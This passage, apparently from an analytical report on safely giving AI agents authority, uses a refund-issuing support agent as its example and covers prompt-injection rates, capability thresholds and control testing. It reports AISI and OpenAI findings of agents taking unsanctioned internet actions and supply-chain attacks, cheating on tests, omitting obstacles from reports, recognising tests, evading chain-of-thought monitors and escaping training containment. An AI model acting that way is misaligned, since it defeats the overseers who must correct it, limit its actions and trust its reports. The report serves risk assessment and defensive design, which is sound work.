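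Developers' own figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat examined four developers' safety documents and found that they used different tests and published different measures. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those arriving through outside material. If the second figure is right, 2.87% of the attacks through outside material succeeded, but a buyer can't compare that with a rate for 15 attempts without knowing how many tries OpenAI allowed. These figures come from a news report, so a buyer should check them in OpenAI's own document.

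Results for one kind of work don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted every attack in a restricted coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. None of these published results covers an agent that reads complaints and issues refunds.

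### What a 1% rate means for an agent that reads strangers' mail

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 emails fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. For *n* independent attempts that each have a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

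| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is ten times more resistant, an attacker has to send ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and a support desk normally answers them, so the attacker can learn what worked. The company could limit how many messages it accepts from one address, but an attacker can easily create new addresses.

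Repeated attacks are not independent, and measured failure rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rate against strong attacks as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

The gap arises largely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's screen-control test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, about nine would have had at least one success. A company that knew only the average could not tell whether its own agent's situation was more like the weak scenario or the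 other 13.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Against the support agent, the first wrongful refund might take 100 emails and each later one about two. At that rate, about 200 more emails would produce 100 more refunds of $200 each, costing the company $20,000, unless a daily limit or an alert employee stopped them.

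Whether 1% is tolerable depends on what one successful attack can do. With the order, card and daily-total checks in the payment system, the company can work out its largest daily loss and budget for it. A 63% chance of an irreversible disclosure through the agent's replies is far too high while the agent can open every customer's record. If the database releases only the sender's own record, a successful attack reveals little that the sender doesn't already know, and a 1% rate might be acceptable.

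Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and an unsolved problem.

### Can a low rate justify more authority?

People who favor giving agents more authority as models improve can point to rapid progress. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 3.7% for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the attack collection from the 2025 competition because its models now resist nearly all of those attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the zero success rate with safeguards as a possible turning point, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

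Developers are also automating the search for weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, so that the company can fix the weaknesses this exposes before wider deployment. OpenAI built the attacking model partly because its latest models had reached the top of the usual robustness tests.

Supporters of wider deployment can fairly add that test attackers have advantages that criminals lack. Anthropic notes that its attackers practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each try. Supporters can also point out that companies let human support staff issue refunds even though staff can be fooled.

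The other side replies that no measured rate is enough, because it covers only the attacks someone tried, and the next attacker will try something else. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored well, and so had Claude Code before Rehberger's attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their competition, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. They call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep strangers' text from controlling its actions.

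OpenAI takes a similar position. In December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. A filter that looks for malicious text then has to recognise lies, often without the context it needs. OpenAI mentions one such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing.

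OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, so its systems limit the refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends asking what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and building those for the agent. For example, if a check detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, the system either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

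The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading, and there is at least one important difference. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next. Anthropic warns that a single planted text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. In the 2026 competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Limits designed for occasional mistakes by individual staff may therefore be too loose for an agent that can repeat the same mistake a thousand times in an afternoon. A limit on total refunds matters more for the agent than for a person.

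The two sides disagree mainly about whether the attackers in a test represent those the agent will face in use. The sceptics have the better case for a well-known agent with access to money or data worth stealing, because attackers have the motive and time to study it. An internal agent that reads only employees' messages faces fewer attackers, and they risk their jobs, so the rate measured in a test may be a reasonable guide to its risk.

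Falling rates are still useful to the support company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing these rates when choosing between models, and the gap between 2% and 94% within 15 attacks is large enough to rule some models out. With the payment checks in place, a lower rate in the company's own tests could also support a higher daily refund total. A lower rate would not justify sending replies without review until the company restricts the database account.

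## What tests of capability and conduct can show

Every test described so far involved an attacker, but Vuppala's workplace agent tried to change a dashboard's permissions when no attacker was present. To judge that kind of risk, an assessor has to find out how much harm the model could do with its access and whether it follows its instructions when nobody is trying to trick it.

In a capability test, testers usually tell the model to do something dangerous in a closed environment, with its safeguards off, and see how far it gets. In a conduct test, they give it a legitimate task, make a forbidden action available, and see whether it takes that action without being asked. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so a capable model that never goes beyond its task may be safer to give access to than a less capable one that does.

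### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity the levels are:

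| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI requires | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that are adequate for this level |

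The Critical definition from April 2025 still applied in September 2026, when OpenAI used it to rate a new model. OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law, but it still uses the *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document covers smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its top two cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

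OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or more skilful prompting may bring out abilities that the testers missed. It has therefore sometimes treated a model as over a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. A high score on an automated test doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and outside evaluations.

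### How the Critical rating limited access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found ways into both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, also reports a large gain. On Irregular's easy tasks against current commercial products, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%.

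OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then gave users different levels of access to the model. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that most paying customers were due to get Astra within days of the release starting on September 3, but that OpenAI had built it to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. Only a small group of testers could use those functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

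The rating also restricted OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the stored model, monitoring of every run in which the model uses tools, and tests of its conduct that it had to pass before internal use. Monitoring can also stop tasks run by companies' agents that use Astra through the API if it detects possible unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

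OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. Later independent tests support the rating itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168.

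The models' cyber safeguards were off in these tests, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

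The finding matters to the support company because, when it mapped attack paths, it treated the payment system's $200 limit as firm on the grounds that the agent can only submit refund requests to that system. If the agent could also run its own code on the company's network, it might attack the payment software directly, and the limit would hold only if that software withstood the attack. The case for giving a model a few narrow tools and no general ones therefore gets stronger as the model becomes more capable.

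### What agents did without being asked

In July 2026, AISI got unplanned evidence about how AI models behave. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity.

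In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

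| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but neither figure is a dependable rate. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Sol's run was also connected to the others, because OpenAI (2026) reports that the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

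The instructions also had gaps. They listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't explain what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, an error made the challenge look impossible within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

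Willison is not at all surprised by the result, because the models had open internet access and no classifiers. He is right that this set-up made the attacks possible, and AISI agrees that nobody sells the models in that configuration. But the runs show how the models behave when little except their own judgement restrains them, and that judgement failed in ten runs. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

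Misconduct can also distort capability tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Every other model AISI tested also tried to cheat at least some of the time. A model that gets the answer by cheating looks more skilled than it is, so AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing capability scores.

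### The September test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then based a deliberate test on what had happened in July. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave a pre-release version of Astra simulated hacking challenges. In the scenario, Astra's earlier attempts had supposedly failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so Astra could not reach real systems or people. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what followed.

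AISI tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install, without being asked to. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI counted a run if the model tried to deliver malicious code, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it.

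The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Within the test, the rates are probably too low, because some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step.

Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often taken unsanctioned actions. Astra took such actions in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. An explicit limit is easy to add and clearly worth including, but an 8% failure rate is far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

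Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs in these scenarios. Each time, it received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Many companies' workflow software sends similar messages to keep a task moving. If the support agent asked whether it could exceed its refund limit and received such a message, it might pay the refund. Approval should therefore come through a separate channel that only an authorised person can use.

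### Why OpenAI's own tests looked better

Four weeks before AISI published this, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best follows its developers' intentions. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding systems exposed as bait. Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra, also without cyber safeguards, never did.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks of the kind its staff give the model. The system flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages. In another it switched off the approval step for each action before scheduling an automated job. Both resemble what Vuppala's agent did. Astra had fewer flags than Sol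 overall, but it searched for credentials more often.

Both organisations' results can be correct. OpenAI mainly reports that Astra respects explicit restrictions, and AISI's rate also fell sharply once the researchers made the restriction explicit. The two also looked for different failures, since OpenAI modelled its bait test on an incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, while AISI looked for supply-chain attacks. A developer's good result on a failure it already knows about is weak evidence about failures it has not anticipated. On September 9, OpenAI added a statement to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

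### A model held back for its conduct

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's stated concern was the model's conduct rather than excessive capability.

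By the same reasoning, the support company shouldn't give the refund function to an agent that handles every complaint well in tests but sometimes pays refunds outside its limits or leaves mistakes out of its reports. The omissions may matter as much as the payments, because staff who audit the agent rely on its account of what it did.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have reported its work better than GPT-6.1 did, since the comparison is with GPT-6. But OpenAI evidently did not require it to match GPT-6 on every conduct test.

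### Models that recognise a test

These results are useful only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in real use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saw signs that Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, who expects future versions always to recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course.

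Recognizing a test can bias a model's results in either direction. A model that knows it is being graded may behave better than it would at work, while one that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in an attack. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their study and believe it may have driven some of Astra's misconduct. Models can also mistake reality for a test. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

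Researchers look for signs of recognition partly in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could also underperform on purpose without detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from instructing the model to evade its monitors, which doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. But a low capability score is less reassuring once a model can fake one, and the *Preparedness Framework* allows for this by using a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

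An essay on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that some of Astra's better behaviour may be a warning sign rather than good news. Taken to its limit, this argument would make every good result worthless. It is more workable to treat good and bad results differently. A model that oversteps in a realistic test has shown that it can overstep, while good behaviour is weaker evidence the more easily the model could have recognised the test.

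### From the laboratory to the support desk

The published conduct tests mostly concern hacking and programming, and none of those described here gave the model a refund function. AISI also removed safeguards that customers would have, which makes its results look worse than normal use. But an agent at work may run for weeks, keep notes between cases and deal with other systems, none of which a short test covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour conduct review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use.

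A better model doesn't necessarily make the decision about access easier. Astra asked for permission in most of AISI's hardest scenarios, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. That looks like better judgement, but Astra also carried out more attacks. Skill may be part of the reason, because a weaker model that tries the same attack can get stuck before it does any damage. GPT-5.5's score of zero therefore doesn't prove it behaved better.

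Companies also tend to give better models more work. If a new model oversteps half as often but handles three times as many cases, the total number of incidents rises by 50%. OpenAI's 34 flags in 54,218 coding tasks come to about one in 1,600. Results from coding tasks are weak evidence about refunds, but at 1,000 refunds a day the same rate would mean about four serious cases a week.

The support company can get more relevant evidence by testing its own agent with its real instructions and simulated versions of its mail and payment tools. The most informative tests are those in which the agent can't reach its goal by permitted means. For example, a customer is owed $380, the agent's payment limit is $200, and the only employee who can approve more is away. The agent should leave the case for that employee and report it accurately. It might instead make two payments of $190, which would defeat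 the purpose of the limit even though each payment is within it.

Even if 300 such runs produced no failures, the true failure rate in cases of this kind could still be about 1%. But a single split payment would be enough to show that the payment system needs a limit on the total refunded per order before the agent can issue refunds.

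## What tests of the controls can show

Suppose the support company responds to the split-payment problem by limiting total refunds on each order to $200. The payment software's manual shows that such a limit exists, and the live settings show whether it is switched on for the agent's account, with the right amount. But neither shows that the system will refuse a second payment of $190. To find out, a tester has to request both payments and then check the ledger.

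OpenAI asks companies to show each control working at the boundary it protects, in normal use and in realistic failures, and to keep a record of what the agent attempted and what happened. An error message on the agent's screen isn't enough, because the payment may have gone through anyway. The same distinction applies to the company's other controls:

| Control | It exists | Its configuration is correct | It works at the point of effect |
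|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit per order | The payment software offers one | It is $200 and covers the agent's account | The ledger shows one payment after a tester requests two |
| Restricted database account | The database supports limits on single records | The agent's live account has those limits | A request for another customer's record returns nothing |
| Approval of replies | Drafts go into a queue | The agent has no other way to send mail | Reviewers stop drafts that testers have made harmful |
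| Off-switch | The control panel has a button | The staff on duty have permission to use it | No payment or message goes out after they press it |

A control can also work in one place and be missing in another. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use and training of its most advanced models, and did not monitor every task in which a model used tools. A test on a monitored task would not have revealed these gaps. The support company should repeat its refund test through every route to a payment, including any bulk-refund tool the agent can call.

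### Enforced limits and advisory checks

An enforced limit, such as a payment threshold, applies regardless of the model's output, while an advisory check, such as a second model's review of a proposed refund, is a judgement about whether an action looks right.

The refund limit and an advisory check need different tests. A tester can try the refund limit on a few cases chosen to cause trouble: exactly $200, one cent more, two requests at the same moment, and a request the agent repeats after a lost connection. If the payment system handles all of them correctly, it should keep doing so until somebody changes the software or its settings. An advisory check has an error rate, so the company needs many trials to measure it, including trials by attackers who adapt to the check's decisions.

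The distinction can be less clear in practice. The company could program the payment system to refuse every refund that the second model rejects. The refusal would then be enforced, but the decision behind it would still be a judgement that an attacker might influence. Human approval also combines enforcement and judgement. Software can block every reply that an employee hasn't approved, but the employee may still miss a stranger's address in the text.

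Testers also need to run legitimate tasks to see whether the controls block too much. OpenAI warns that brittle controls push people towards tools that the company governs less closely. It also wants operators to know which boundary blocked a task and what would justify an exception.

### Choosing permissions for each task

An experiment published in September 2026 measured both kinds of error. Many companies give an agent one fixed set of permissions that covers everything its job might require. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that chooses permissions for each task. It grants a permission only if three sources allow it:

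- a fixed ceiling on what each department's agents may ever have;
- a classifier, here a small language model, that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs;
- fixed rules, drawn from company policy, against dangerous combinations such as reading the database and sending web requests.

The dataset contained 600 tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks, tested it on the other 100, and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that was given only six examples.

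| | Noyan's classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |

Noyan decided before the experiment that a usable system must wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. No setting of either model met both conditions. The strictest setting of Noyan's classifier raised its precision to 0.941 but denied something necessary to 27% of tasks. These rates are also uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks. A measured rate of 21%, for example, could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 14% to 30%.

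Noyan argues for the system mainly by measuring how much access it removes. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that agents would have if each were given all 15 permissions. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts necessary permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

With the classifier in place, the rules against combinations of permissions never removed a permission. Noyan then calculated their effect if an attacker bypassed the classifier and the agent received every permission under its department's ceiling. In that case the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Nearly all the blocked tasks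 needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair, but has not tested this.

A company that measured the rules only in normal operation would have found no benefit and might have removed them. Testing a backup control requires switching off the controls in front of it. For the refund limit, that means sending forbidden requests straight to the payment system, as if an attacker already controlled the model, because waiting for the model to make such a request would mostly test the model rather than the limit.

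The results for a support desk are less encouraging than the 84.4%. The imaginary company's customer success department may read the database and email customers, so Noyan exempted it from the rule against that combination, and the rules removed nothing from its ceiling. The support agent needs the same two permissions, and a rule forbidding the pair would stop it working. A narrower permission, to read one customer's record instead of the whole database, would give more protection. Noyan similarly proposes splitting the broad permission to read the database by how sensitive the data is, because that one permission accounted for a quarter of the classifier's unnecessary grants.

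All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure resistance to attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description. A support desk that used customers' emails as task descriptions would be very vulnerable, because a stranger could include a request for permissions in a complaint.

### When a person approves each action

The support agent's replies currently depend on an employee reading every draft. Meta concedes that people may confirm warnings blindly in its own design. Similarly, an employee who has approved several hundred harmless drafts may stop reading closely before a harmful one arrives.

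The company can't tell from the approval rate whether this is happening. A reviewer who approves 99% of drafts may be careless, or may be working with an agent that is right 99% of the time. The company needs to know what share of harmful drafts its reviewers stop, which it can measure by planting some. Testers could add 50 drafts containing another customer's address to the queue over a month, with software holding back any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers approve five, they have missed 10%, although with so few drafts the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Repeating the test would show whether the same reviewers miss more after six months, or at the end of a shift.

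What reviewers see also matters. OpenAI wants them to see the proposed effect, the resource it changes and the destination, because they learn very little from the name of a familiar service. Instead of asking "Use the payment tool?", a useful refund request would show the amount, the order, what the customer paid, any earlier refunds and the card that will receive the money. For a reply, the screen should show the recipient beside the name of every customer whose record the agent opened.

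These details should come from the payment system and the database, because the agent's summary may leave out something that would make an employee refuse. The system must also carry out exactly what the employee approved. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient afterwards, the change should need a new approval.

Carefully reviewing the 1,000 refunds that the team expects every day would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, which is more than four employees could do in a working day. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them all in a little over eight hours without breaks, but would have little time to check anything.

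Two US officials disagreed about this problem at a Washington conference on October 21, 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let AI tools do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

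The officials may disagree less than they seem to. A person can be "in the loop" without approving every action, and Rojas still wants people to receive the reports. The difficult case is an agent that proposes more actions than its reviewers can examine properly. Rojas has the stronger argument when the actions are reversible and software limits the total loss, because hurried approval then adds little. But an irreversible disclosure is no safer because reviewers are scarce. If the company doesn't have enough staff to review such actions, it can decline to give the agent authority to take them.

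Unlike approval, monitoring may not catch a harmful action until it is under way, so Rojas's arrangement works only if somebody can stop the agent quickly. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal said the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

### How much a second control adds

Companies often combine imperfect controls. Suppose a reviewing model misses 10% of harmful actions and an employee also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is 1% (10% of 10%) only if the failures are independent, meaning that the employee is equally likely to miss an action whether or not the model missed it.

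The general formula multiplies the model's miss rate by the employee's miss rate among the actions that the model missed. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the model lets 100 through. The result then depends on how the employee does with those 100:

| Employee's miss rate on what the model missed | Harmful actions that pass both | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 10 | 1% |
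| 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100% (they fail together) | 100 | 10% |

If both controls fail on the same cases, the second adds nothing. This can happen when both rely on the same information. A reviewing model and an employee who both read the agent's summary will both miss whatever it leaves out. Two copies of one model are likely to misjudge the same email. Controls that rely on different things can do better than 1%, because each may catch exactly what the other misses. For example, a rule that every refund must match a paid order doesn't depend on the wording of any email.

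An attacker will also look for cases in which several controls fail at once. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Assessing each weakness separately would have underestimated the risk.

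To measure the combined rate, testers must send the same harmful actions through both controls and count how many get past both. This takes more trials than people expect. If the model lets 30 of 300 test actions through and the employee then misses three of those 30, the employee's miss rate on those actions is 10% and the combined rate is 1%. But with only 30 cases, the employee's true miss rate could be as high as about 26%, which would make the combined rate about 2.6%.

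### OpenAI tests its own containment

OpenAI had to test its controls against its own models in September 2026. It had paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access through a configuration error. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that upgrades the company made after an earlier attack had proved insufficient. Those upgrades had followed a two-week pause for hardening and red-teaming, according to *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026). Either that work missed the September error or the error appeared later. Either way, a test in August had not shown that the system would be safe a month later.

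On October 23, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its account of what it did before resuming. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments used for training. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity models and attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents received source code and configuration details, and had goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal boundary.

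This was a demanding test, since most attackers start with much less information. Using copies also kept the live systems safe. But a result from a copy applies to the live system only as far as the two match. Slight differences in configuration are among the easiest mistakes to make, and an error of that kind led to the September incident.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems, communicated across barriers and reached the live internet. The weaknesses included previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and notified the makers of the affected products. It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause.

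According to The Tribune, OpenAI said afterwards that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitoring. A difficult route could still exist, or an easy one that the monitoring would detect. This narrow claim is reasonable because tests can't prove that there are no weaknesses, but it means safety depends partly on detecting an escape and stopping it in time.

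The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified this.

Some of the added safety comes from giving the models less access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would look like. Without such a criterion, outsiders can't tell which test result should change the policy.

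After its own agents acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Readers can compare this report with the earlier promise. However, the conditions only describe changes to make, so a company that copied the approach should also state the test results it expects those changes to produce.

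OpenAI has since made its own testing continuous. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), teams of its strongest models keep attacking the containment, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Repeated testing makes sense because each new model may find a way through a boundary that held against the last one.

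### Stop and revocation drills

Detecting a problem helps little if nobody can stop it. Diario TI reports that during the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. The automatic stop then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. By that standard, the run lasted roughly two hours too long.

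A similar delay would be expensive for the support company. If the payment system accepted ten refunds a minute and had no daily limit, a compromised agent could pay out up to $30,000 in 15 minutes and $300,000 in two and a half hours.

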